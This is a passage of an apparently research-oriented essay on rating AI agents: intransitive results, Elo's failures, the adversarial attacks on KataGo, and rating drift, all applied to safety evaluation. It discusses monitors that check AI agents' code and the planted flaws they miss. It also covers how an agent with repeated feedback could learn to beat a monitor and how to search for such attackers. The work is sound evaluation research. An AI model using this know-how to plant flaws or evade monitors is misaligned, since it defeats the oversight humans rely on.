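| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. Some of the improvement from the extra coordinates is automatic, because they add 16 more numbers to fit only 28 pairings among eight programs. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) develops the same split further, using known features of the agents to explain some of the circular part.

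### Transitive but not additive

Wrong probabilities may be a bigger problem in practice than full circles. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) shows that Elo can even get the order wrong when there is no circle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A is the best of the three in direct games. But if each pair plays 100 games, A wins 110 in total and B wins 140, 95 of them against C, so Elo ranks B first and predicts that it will beat A 61% of the time.

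Their alternative, the disc decomposition, gives each agent two numbers, a strength s and a consistency v. When all the consistencies are positive, the log-odds that A beats B are

v_A × v_B × (s_A − s_B)

The stronger agent is always the favorite, so the results are transitive. Consistency determines how reliably an agent beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. In the 60% example, B needs a consistency about 4.2 times that of A and C. B's results against both are fairly predictable, while A and C are erratic enough that their games with each other are closer to even. If every agent has the same consistency, the formula reduces to Elo.

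The general formula also allows negative consistencies, which let it describe a circle. Bertrand and colleagues proved that, apart from borderline cases, one such pair of numbers per agent describes either a fully transitive game or one in which all the agents belong to a single circle. Any table of results is a sum of such games, at most one of which is transitive, so an evaluator can find the largest component and check whether it is transitive or circular.

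The chess data covered 4.7 million online games between players rated at least 2,200. Among pairs who had met more than 80 times, the largest component was fully transitive. Results for the video game StarCraft II were less transitive than for chess, even with more than 200 games per pair. The chess result covers an unusual group, since strong players who meet online that often are probably well matched and know each other's habits.

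They also tested predictions by hiding 20% of the pairings in tables of results from many games. Averaged over the tables, the disc decomposition predicted the hidden results better than both Elo and multidimensional Elo, and it used fewer numbers per agent than multidimensional Elo. But one pair of numbers per agent wasn't always enough. In an artificial table that mixed an Elo game and a circular game equally, Elo's mean squared error was 0.036. One pair reduced it only to 0.034, while two pairs reduced it to 0.0025. In tables of pure noise, extra numbers made the predictions worse, so an evaluator should add them only if they improve predictions of hidden results.

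### Whether cycles shrink as skill rises

Circular results would matter little for forecasts about superhuman agents if they disappeared among the strongest agents. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that this is roughly what happens in games people play for fun. They compare such games to a spinning top, with skill as the vertical axis and circular results as the width. The top is wide in the middle because many different mediocre strategies beat each other in circles, and narrow at both ends because there are few ways to be excellent or to lose to everyone.

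"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof uses players who identify themselves to each other by where they place their early stones. They then look up which of them is supposed to win, and the other loses on purpose. Nobody would play like this, so the proof doesn't show how strong players fare against each other.

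The evidence for the narrow top comes from experiments on nine games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a 3×3 board. For most of the games, the researchers built about 1,000 agents from search programs with different depths and random seeds, including some designed to lose. They found the mix of agents that no other agent could beat on average, set those agents aside as the top group, and repeated the process with the rest. The groups were largest at middle skill levels and became small toward the top, but the strongest group in 3×3 Go still had more than one style of play.

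Their counterexample, Blotto, seems more relevant to safety testing. Two players secretly divide their troops between several battlefields, and a good player has to be unpredictable because any fixed division loses to some other division. In this game, the groups kept growing as skill rose. An AI agent choosing where to hide a flaw and a monitor without time to check every file are arguably playing a game more like Blotto than chess.

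Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in over a billion human games from two chess websites. Circles were most common between ratings of about 1,300 and 1,700 and rarer above and below. The "players" in this analysis are rating bands that each average over many people, so it can't show circles between individuals. Where two bands had no games against each other, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang used Elo's prediction instead. Elo's predictions cannot form a circle, and such gaps are most likely at the extremes. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

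Part of the pattern also follows from simple counting. Every circle of three that includes an agent contains one opponent it beats and one that beats it. In a pool of 101 agents, an agent that loses to 50 of the others can be in up to 2,500 such circles, but one that loses to only two can be in at most 196. An agent that beats everyone in the pool is in none, even if opponents outside the pool could beat it.

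There are also reasons to expect circles near the top. The blogger apriiori notes in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* that elite players study a particular opponent's openings and may choose a slightly inferior line that this opponent won't have prepared for. The attack on KataGo also forms a circle, since the attacking programs beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The spinning top is a reasonable guess about a pool of agents trained to play well, but it doesn't do much to justify skipping the test.

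### How copies of one agent change the ratings

AI companies often release several versions of a model that behave almost alike. Adding such near-copies of an agent has no effect on the expected rating gaps between agents if the triangle condition holds, but a large effect if it fails.

In the 60% example, the fit with one copy of each agent gives A a 70% chance against C. With ten copies of B, this rises to 82%, though the true figure is still 60%, because most of the evidence about A and C now comes from their games against B. The prediction can also be too low. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B, Elo gives A only about a 63% chance against C.

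In the circular example, any of the three agents can rank first, depending on how many copies of each are included. If every agent plays every other equally often, the one with the highest total score gets the highest rating. With one copy of each, A ranks first. Adding a second copy of C puts B first, since B usually beats C. Four copies of A, with one each of B and C, put C first. Whoever decides which models enter a leaderboard can therefore influence the ranking without changing any match result.

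Adding copies of an agent doesn't change the ratings under Nash averaging, a method proposed by Balduzzi and colleagues. It uses an imaginary game in which two players each choose an agent, or a mix of agents, and score the average log-odds that their choice beats the other player's. The method finds a mix that no other choice can beat on average, taking the most even one if there are several, and rates each agent by its average log-odds against that mix. In the circular example, the mix is about 40% A, 20% B and 40% C, and all three agents tie. If a second copy of C is added, the two copies share C's 40% and the ratings stay the same.

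This protection has drawbacks. In the 60% example, A beats both others, so the mix contains only A. The method then rates B and C only by their games against A, where C wins 40% and B wins 30%. It therefore ranks C above B, although B beats C 70% of the time. The mix can also change abruptly after a small change in the results.

The same problem appears when Nash averaging weights tasks as well as agents. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight agents on 54 Atari video games, and it based the ranking on only four games. When they added a random player and human scores, it again used four games, only one of which was the same. On AgentBench, which has eight tasks for language models, it put 86.5% of the weight on online shopping. This was the only task on which GPT-4 didn't come first, and the method ranked GPT-4 equal with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

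Lanctot and colleagues prefer to treat each task or game as a voter that ranks the agents. The evaluator can then choose a voting rule for its known properties. They recommend maximal lotteries, which guarantees that an agent that beats every other in a majority of votes wins, and that copies don't change the result. The rule selects a mix of agents that no other mix would beat in a vote. Applying it repeatedly and removing the winners each time ranks the agents correctly as A, B, C in the 60% example, and puts all three in one group in the circular example.

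Voting rules can also predict well. Lanctot and colleagues used 28,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, to predict the finishing order in another 3,000. Several voting rules made fewer errors than Elo, though one did significantly worse. But a ranking by votes contains no win probability, so it can support a claim that one agent is better than another, but not that a monitor will miss at most 5% of planted flaws.

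### Circular judgments by language models

A language model that judges which of two answers is better can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even when all three answer the same question. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested for such circles in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chatbots. They had a judge compare every pair of three models' answers to each instruction, in both orders. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of the instructions produced a circle, depending on the trio of models, and the highest rate came from three models of similar quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% for every trio.

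A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three tosses are circles. GPT-3.5 Turbo was therefore not much more consistent than chance on these answers, which fits the researchers' suspicion that it could not tell which were better.

When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, they found no circles among the 20 models they compared, although some appeared when they showed each pair in only one random order. But additivity still failed. AlpacaEval normally ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline model, and the ranking changed with the baseline. When they instead compared every model with every other and fitted the Bradley–Terry model, the ranking's correlation with the human-voted ranking on Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Comparing all the pairs thus made the ranking less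 arbitrary, even though the Bradley–Terry model did not fit exactly.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a much higher figure for Qwen2.5-Max, 68%, but theirs is the share of answers that belong to any group linked by a circle. One circle can include many answers, and in their count a tie can also complete a circle. When they removed the inconsistent comparisons from the data used to train a smaller judge, its figure fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, but its agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6%. Making a judge more consistent apparently does little to make it right, and a judge could avoid contradicting itself just by always preferring the longer answer.

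Leaderboards based on human votes usually also use the Bradley–Terry model, as *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) describes. Counts of circles in individual model judgments can't be used to estimate how often those votes form circles, because different people vote on different questions.

### Choosing triangles and counting games

An evaluator should start with the triangles that the safety claim depends on. If the claim is about A and C, and their rating gap comes from games against B, then A and C need to play each other. The evaluator should repeat the test with other intermediate agents that differ from B in design and training, since a near-copy of B would only repeat the result. To test a whole pool, the evaluator only needs to check the triangles that include one particular agent, because if those all sum to zero, so do the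 rest. For 20 agents, this reduces the number of triangles to check from 1,140 to 171.

For monitors and coding agents, the test uses a square of two monitors and two agents instead of a triangle, because monitors don't play against each other. Suppose the first monitor catches 90% of one agent's flaws and 80% of the other's, which are odds of 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the second monitor catches 80% of the first agent's flaws, the model predicts odds of 4 × 4/9, or a catch rate of 64%, against the second agent. The evaluator can then measure that rate directly to check the prediction.

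The number of games depends on how large an error would matter. If A beats B and B beats C 70% of the time, these numbers give about an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level:

| A's true win rate against C | Error in the triangle | Games per pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 224 points | 65 |
| 75% | 104 points | 330 |
| 80% | 54 points | 1,300 |

This roughly agrees with the simulations by Hamilton and colleagues. Their index of non-transitivity took more than 1,000 games per pair to settle near its true value, but it gave a clear indication much earlier. Showing that the results form a real circle is a separate task. If C truly beats A 60% of the time, the two must play about 200 games to establish that A is not the favorite.

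Lopsided pairings take many more games to test. Suppose A is a 10 to 1 favorite over B, and B is a 10 to 1 favorite over C, so the model predicts that A beats C 99% of the time. If the true figure is 98.3%, the model is off by about 100 Elo points, and detecting that error takes about 2,000 games per pairing. The test is therefore weakest for the large gaps in strength that safety claims tend to rely on.

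With 171 triangles, a 5% test will also raise eight or nine false alarms on average, even if the model is perfect. Two remedies are to use a stricter threshold or to test all the pairings together, as *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) does for model judges. It fits the Bradley–Terry model to some of the comparisons and predicts the rest, then does the same using only each pair's raw win rate. If the raw rates predict better, the Bradley–Terry model is probably wrong. If the model predicts better, that is weaker evidence that it is right, because raw rates from a few games are noisy and easy to beat.

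### What to report when the test fails

If A beats C more often than A beats B or B beats C, but not at the predicted rate, the evaluator can try another curve and test it on new pairings. If the order is right but no curve fits, the report can keep the ranking of the tested agents as long as it agrees with their direct results. The win probabilities should then come from direct games or from a model with more numbers per agent that has predicted held-out results well. If the results form a cycle, the evaluator should publish the win rate for each pairing and not call any agent in the cycle the strongest. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* recommends describing a ranking in such cases as a summary of the comparisons, not as a true order of preference.

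The report should also state which agents were in the pool and how many games each pair played, because both now affect the ratings. If A and C cannot play each other, the evaluator can use the errors in other triangles to estimate roughly how far off the forecast might be. Suppose the forecasts for similar triangles were off by as much as 224 points in either direction. The predicted gap of 294 points could then be anything from 70 to 518, so the evaluator should replace the forecast of 84.5% with a range from 60% to 95%.

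## Searching for an opponent that defeats the forecast

A rating predicts an agent's average results against opponents like those in its pool, but many safety claims are about its results against its worst possible opponent. The two can differ even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a player picks rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Against a pool of players who pick all three equally often, he scores 50%, so he gets the same rating as a perfect player. But an opponent who notices the habit can pick paper every time and score 55%.

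Exploitability measures this kind of weakness. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it as the amount the best possible opponent wins beyond the value of the game, which is what that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly:

exploitability of A = (best average score any opponent can get against A) − (value of the game)

If a draw counts as half a point, the value of rock-paper-scissors is 0.5, so the player who favors rock has an exploitability of 0.05. A player who always picks rock would also score 50% against the pool, but his exploitability is 0.5, the highest possible.

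In a small game, a computer can find the best opponent exactly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this with linear programming, and warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' quirks but have serious weaknesses of their own. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, far too many for this method, so researchers can only search for a good opponent. If they find one that scores 80% against an agent, and the players take turns going first so that the game's value is 50%, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.3. This is only a lower bound, because someone else may find a better opponent.

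An adversarial policy is an agent trained to beat one particular opponent. Training one can be much easier than training a good player, because an opponent that never changes is part of the environment, like the layout of a maze. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used this method to test an AI player of the bluffing game Liar's Poker and found that a small network was enough for the attacker.

Results between ordinary agents are poor predictors of how such a search will turn out. In the card game studied in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), closely matched agents finished 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The researchers ran the attack only once per agent, so some of that difference may be due to luck.

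### The attack on KataGo

KataGo seemed a hard target because many enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019, apparently without finding the flaws that Wang and colleagues exploited. Their attacker could use KataGo's neural network to evaluate any position, but it could not read the network's weights. During games, it could only make legal moves.

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, whereas the adversary started from a random network and learned by playing a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary trained only on its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player would lose every game against the full program, so the researchers began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won often enough. After reaching the strongest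 network, they raised KataGo's search in steps to 131,072 visits per move.

The first flaw they found was that KataGo sometimes passed too early. The adversary secured one corner, left a few stones scattered through KataGo's territory, and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game, and under the computer scoring rules it got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took only 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while its moves could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

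They repeated the search against the patched program and found a more serious flaw. The new adversary builds a small group of stones inside KataGo's territory and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
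|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits per move in all these games. The first two rows are against the patched program, but the adversary did just as well against the unpatched one, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games when the program used 4,096 visits. The last row is less precise because it covers 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

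KataGo's creator, David Wu, explained the likely cause in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. A group's survival depends partly on its liberties, the empty points next to it. Wu thinks the network counts them by passing running totals from each stone to its neighbors. When the stones form a ring, the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and evaluates the group as safe. Large rings that affect the result probably occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, so training put little pressure on KataGo to learn a better method. Wu was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right.

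More search corrected some of KataGo's mistakes, but not all of them. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of them. But the fully trained adversary set traps that took longer to play out. In five positions from games the adversary won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits. Even 10 million visits takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

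People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help during play, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since beaten several more Go programs in the same way.

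### The adversary has no sensible rating

By the logistic formula, the adversary's 95.7% win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits puts it 540 points above KataGo. KataGo's estimated rating was already 4,500 with an eighth as many visits, compared with 3,845 for the top human. The adversary's rating should therefore be at least 5,040, and the top human should beat it about once in 970 games.

A novice among the researchers beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it chose its moves as if its human opponents would play like KataGo, but Wang and colleagues doubt that modeling them better would have helped much.

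If ratings predicted results among the adversary, KataGo and the novice, the gaps around this cycle would sum to zero. The adversary leads KataGo by 540 points. KataGo leads the best human by at least 655, and so leads the novice by much more. The novice leads the adversary, so the sum is more than 1,195 points and probably several thousand. The claim that such cycles shrink as skill rises is about agents trained to play well, which the adversary was not.

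Rating software would still produce a number. Suppose the adversary plays 1,000 games against KataGo, rated 4,500, and wins 957. It also plays 1,000 against an amateur rated 1,500 and wins 100. If those two ratings stay fixed, the best fit for the adversary is about 4,010:

| Opponent | Adversary's real score | Score predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 95.7% | 5.7% |
| Amateur | 10% | Almost 100% |

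The fit ranks the adversary above the best human and badly mispredicts its results against both opponents. The adversary's rating would be 5,040 based only on its games against KataGo and about 1,120 based only on its games against the amateur.

Even a low win rate can reveal a serious flaw in the loser if the winner is otherwise a bad player. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having practiced against either. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers pointed out that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top human would be rated about 3,245, among the best 250 people. The adversary won that often against a program stronger than any human, yet it lost to the researcher, a self-described weak amateur.

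### Defenses and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with these rings to start 0.08% of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against the newest network at only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved networks, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, using a slight variation on the same trick.

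Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defense and two others. In the second defense, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against that adversary. In the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighboring points, as Wu explained, while a transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly.

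| Target | New attack | Attacker's win rate (target's visits) | Attacker's training compute as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | "Atari", a more complex ring | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% |
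| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and then the rule against repeating a position stops it from recapturing in time. The other attacks all use rings, although each defended version had trained on many rings or had a different kind of network.

The defenses helped somewhat. The version from the ninth round usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and new attacks on it worked less well when it searched more. However, it was about 115 points weaker than the original KataGo in ordinary play, losing 66% of their games with equal search.

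The attack on the transformer used more than four times as much compute in total as the transformer's own training, mainly because the transformer was a small program with little training. Most of the attack's compute went into training the original adversary, and adapting it took about 73% of the compute used to train the transformer. Even without adaptation, the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, so the flaw can't come only from convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it comes from training a program against itself, which gives the program little reason to explore positions that it never creates.

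*Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has since released its own transformer networks and that they are significantly stronger. The 2024 results show that a transformer can have the flaw, but finding out how often an attacker could beat these particular networks requires a new search.

### Whether KataGo is still superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argued that strong Go programs shouldn't be called superhuman, because people can beat them and it shouldn't matter how those people learned to do it. If someone uses a computer to study the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's games, finds a weakness in his favorite opening and wins, that person has still beaten Carlsen.

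A critic in the comments replied that the search had used 7% to 14% as much compute as KataGo's whole training. The critic doubted that beating Carlsen after playing millions of games against a perfect simulation of him would really count as beating him. The essay's author answered that such a search would surely find flaws in Carlsen's play, but probably none that a weak player could use. The author's argument seems better, because the adversary that beats KataGo can't beat a novice.

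A match in July 2026 gives a better idea of KataGo's strength in ordinary play. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) put the value of the two stones at about 17 points and said KataGo had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. Shin lost the first game badly, then won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points by avoiding fights and protecting his lead. Most observers had not expected him to win the match, so KataGo's advantage over people may be smaller than they thought. But three games on unequal terms are weak evidence, and Shin won only with a handicap.

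The world's best player received two handicap stones, while Pelrine, an amateur who knew the flaw, had given a KataGo bot nine. The versions and conditions were different, but ordinary playing strength can't explain a difference that large.

Tseng and colleagues suggest a separate standard, human robustness. A program is not human-robust if an observer who knows where it is about to go wrong could hand a few decisions to a person of ordinary skill, and that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do much better than the program. KataGo fails this test because amateurs can easily see how to save the ring. It can still be superhuman in the usual sense of having a higher rating than the best human. For a safety claim, saying which opponents the program beats is more useful than arguing over whether to call it superhuman.

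### Whether the flaw is special to Go

The weakness involving rings is specific to Go, and Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But there are also reasons to expect robustness to be easier to achieve in Go. A player has few legal moves, the goal is clear, and programs already play ordinary games far better than people do. They also train against an opponent that is trying to beat them. Tseng and colleagues therefore expect robustness to be harder to achieve in less restricted settings.

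Similar attacks work elsewhere. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents for a two-player fighting game, froze them, and then trained a new opponent to beat each one. Agents trained with one standard method lost 91% to 96% of their fights against these opponents, depending on which side they played. Training agents against a varied population of opponents helped, but human testers could still beat some of the agents fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moment. The agents were apparently not superhuman, so these results are weaker evidence about programs like KataGo.

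The best evidence that agents don't have to be exploitable comes from games like poker, where researchers have training methods that aim directly at unexploitable play. In Liar's Poker, the exploiter's average winnings fell to about 0.25 units per round against later versions of the AI player. That figure is only a lower bound on what the best possible exploiter could win, but it suggests that the choice of training method matters.

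### Whether an attacker can practice on a frozen copy

The attack requires a fixed copy of the system that the attacker can query without limit. This is realistic for any program people can download and often for one they can buy, but less so if the developer limits access or keeps changing the system. After KataGo's developer added positions from two new attacks to its training, one attack's win rate fell from 65% against the old network to 3% against a later one at the same search level. Tseng and colleagues also suggest defenses that learn from attacks while they are happening, which a test against a fixed copy can't measure.

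Keeping a system secret protects it only partly, because an attacker may be able to practice on a similar public one. The adversary had never practiced against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, and Pelrine could beat Leela Zero with a method developed on KataGo.

The evaluator of a monitor that checks an AI agent's code has to consider what the agent could learn about the monitor. If the agent can submit code thousands of times and see which submissions pass, it has something close to Wang and colleagues' access. If it gets one attempt and no feedback, a search with unlimited practice will overstate the risk, unless the agent can practice on a similar monitor.

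### How hard to search, and what to say if nothing turns up

The cost of the KataGo attack gives a rough idea of how hard an evaluator has to look. These are the adversary's results at different stages of its training, against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits:

| Attacker's compute as a share of KataGo's | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 7.6% | 94% |
| 14% | 95.7% |

Tseng and colleagues later estimated that KataGo's training used more compute than Wang and colleagues thought, which would reduce the 14% figure to about 10%. With only about 1% as much compute as KataGo's training, the adversary had just begun to beat KataGo playing without search and had not yet discovered the ring attack, so an evaluator who stopped there would have missed the flaw.

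If a system cost $1 billion to train, spending 14% of that on a search would come to $140 million. Later searches can cost less because they can start from earlier attacks. The successful attack on the May 2024 KataGo began with an existing adversary and needed only about 0.7% of the target's training compute on top of what earlier researchers had used. A real attacker could save money in the same way, so the evaluator should try every known attack first and then adapt the best ones.

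Some searches should also start from scratch, or at least from an attacker that hasn't learned the known attack. Tseng and colleagues found the gift and atari attacks by starting from an early adversary that didn't yet use rings. Other methods search directly for situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one that needs no training at all and takes much less compute to run.

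A search can fail even when the target has a serious flaw. The atari attack stopped improving at a 4% win rate against the nine-round KataGo at 4,096 visits, but a different adversary with more training won 59% under the same conditions. During the nine rounds, three of the adversaries did relatively badly, which made their targets look robust. The final adversary beat those targets too, so the researchers concluded that the earlier ones had got stuck.

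If each search has a one in three chance of missing a flaw, three independent searches will all miss it about 4% of the time. Searches that use the same method tend to miss the same flaws, so the real figure is probably higher. The evaluator can test the method by first running it, with the same budget, on a system with a known flaw, such as KataGo from before December 2022. If the method finds nothing there, its failure to find a flaw in the new system is very weak evidence that none exists.

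If several searches fail to find an attacker that defeats the monitor, the evaluator should test the best attacker found on new tasks, since its results on the tasks used to select it will be partly luck. Suppose it gets 2 of 300 planted flaws past the monitor. The evaluator can then say that this attacker's true success rate is probably below about 2%, and that several searches with a stated method, budget and level of access found nothing better. A better attacker may still exist, so this doesn't show that every attacker would succeed less than 2% of the time.

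## Keeping the rating scale constant over time

Suppose an evaluator rates a monitor at 2,000 in January and a new coding agent at 1,500 in December. The 500-point gap predicts that the monitor will miss about 5% of the flaws the agent plants. But if the same ability earns 80 fewer points in December than in January, the agent would have been rated 1,580 in January. The real gap is then 420 points, and the monitor will miss about 8%.

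A scale can sink like this even if nobody's skill changes. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) notes that only rating differences matter. We therefore can't use today's games to detect a shift that affects every rating equally.

### How a pool gains and loses points

Chess federations don't refit their whole history after every tournament. They adjust each player's rating by

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

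where K sets how far one game can move a rating. If both players have a K of 20, one player gains exactly what the other loses, and the pool's total stays the same.

Four equally strong players are all rated 1,600, and a fifth player who is just as good joins with a rating of 1,200. The formula gives the newcomer an expected score of 9% against the others, but the real figure is 50%, so each early game moves about 8 points on average from an established player to the newcomer. The five ratings still add up to 7,600, and equal players end up with roughly equal ratings, so all five settle at about 1,520. The original four have each lost about 80 points without playing any worse.

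Departing players can have the opposite effect. Suppose five equal players start at 1,600 and one declines until he is 200 points weaker than the rest. His rating settles at 1,440 and theirs at 1,640. When he retires, the 160 points he lost stay with the other four, who have not improved.

Most chess players join as novices and retire stronger, so they take more points out of the pool than they brought in, which deflates ratings. Rating floors can inflate them. FIDE, the international federation, long listed only players rated at least 2,200. A player whose true strength was 2,150 could get onto the list only by being overrated, and then lost points to the others before dropping off it. Federations try to offset deflation by giving newcomers a larger K. If the newcomer in the example had a K of 40, he would gain about 16 points a game while his opponent lost 8, which adds 8 points to the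 pool.

Leaderboards for AI models often recalculate all ratings together from every game, so no points pass from one model to another. But the operator still has to choose a zero point, and that can move too. Suppose a leaderboard keeps its average rating at 1,000, and ten models join that are 200 points stronger than the ten already there. The average rating of the old models then falls from 1,000 to 900.

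### Whether chess ratings inflated

The average rating of the world's top 100 chess players rose from about 2,550 in the decade after 1975 to 2,703 in 2012. Either the best players had become much stronger or the ratings had inflated, and the players of 1978 could not play those of 2008 to settle the question.

Regan and Haworth instead judged the players by their moves. In *Chess Research and Public Interests*, Regan (2026) writes that he began this work after the cheating scandal at the 2006 world championship. He started from the idea that a strong player is more likely to find the best move when it is much better than the alternatives.

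The chess program Rybka 3 scored up to 50 possible moves in each position. For each move, the researchers calculated its error δ, meaning how much worse it was than the best move, and they counted errors for less when one side was already well ahead. They then modeled players of a given rating with two numbers, a sensitivity s and a consistency c. Each move gets a weight

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

and its probability is p₀^(1/y), where p₀ is the probability of the best move, chosen so that all the probabilities add up to 1. A smaller s means a player who notices smaller errors. If there are only two moves and one is a full pawn worse on the adjusted scale, the values fitted to 2,600-rated players give a 92% chance of choosing the better one. For 1,600-rated players, the chance is 82%.

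If ratings had inflated, players rated 2,500 in 2008 would have made worse moves than players rated 2,500 in 1978. These are the fitted values of s for games in which both players had about the same rating:

| Rating | 1976–1979 | 1991–1994 | 2006–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,600 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.089 |
| 2,500 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| 2,400 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| 2,300 | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.111 |

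Regan and Haworth concluded that ratings had inflated little or not at all, and had if anything deflated, so the top players of the 2000s really had become stronger. Judging by how much s changes from one rating level to the next, the differences across each row correspond to roughly 50 rating points or less. They had not yet calculated confidence intervals, so they could have missed a drift of that size.

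They estimated Rybka's strength at the search depth they used at only about 2,650 to 2,700, no better than the best players it was evaluating. This matters less for comparing periods, since the same engine scored all of them, although players who trained with computers may have learned moves that engines rate highly. It would matter much more for a superhuman agent, because a weaker engine would score some of the agent's best moves as mistakes.

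### The correction of 2024

After 2009 the scale clearly did go wrong, mostly at the lower end. Sonas (2024), a consultant to FIDE, analyzed five years of games in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*. Players with a 200-point advantage should score 76%, but they scored only 68%, which is what the Elo formula predicts for a gap of 131 points. Players rated about 1,000 should score 8% against players rated about 1,400, but they scored 19%.

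Sonas's explanation was that the ratings had become too spread out. Between ratings of 1,000 and 2,000, differences in playing strength were about 60% as large as the differences in rating. This is worse than a uniform shift because it also makes forecasts of today's games wrong.

He mainly blamed the formula that set newcomers' first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, some newcomers started too low and others too high, and their effects on the pool roughly canceled out. Players who started in the 1,100s gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, while those who started above 2,000 lost points. Later, far more newcomers started at the bottom, and the most common first ratings were between 1,000 and 1,199. These newcomers took points from their opponents, who became underrated and took points from their own opponents in turn. The top players were affected last. The number of players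 rated 2,200 or more stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 from 2010 on, even though the pool was growing quickly.

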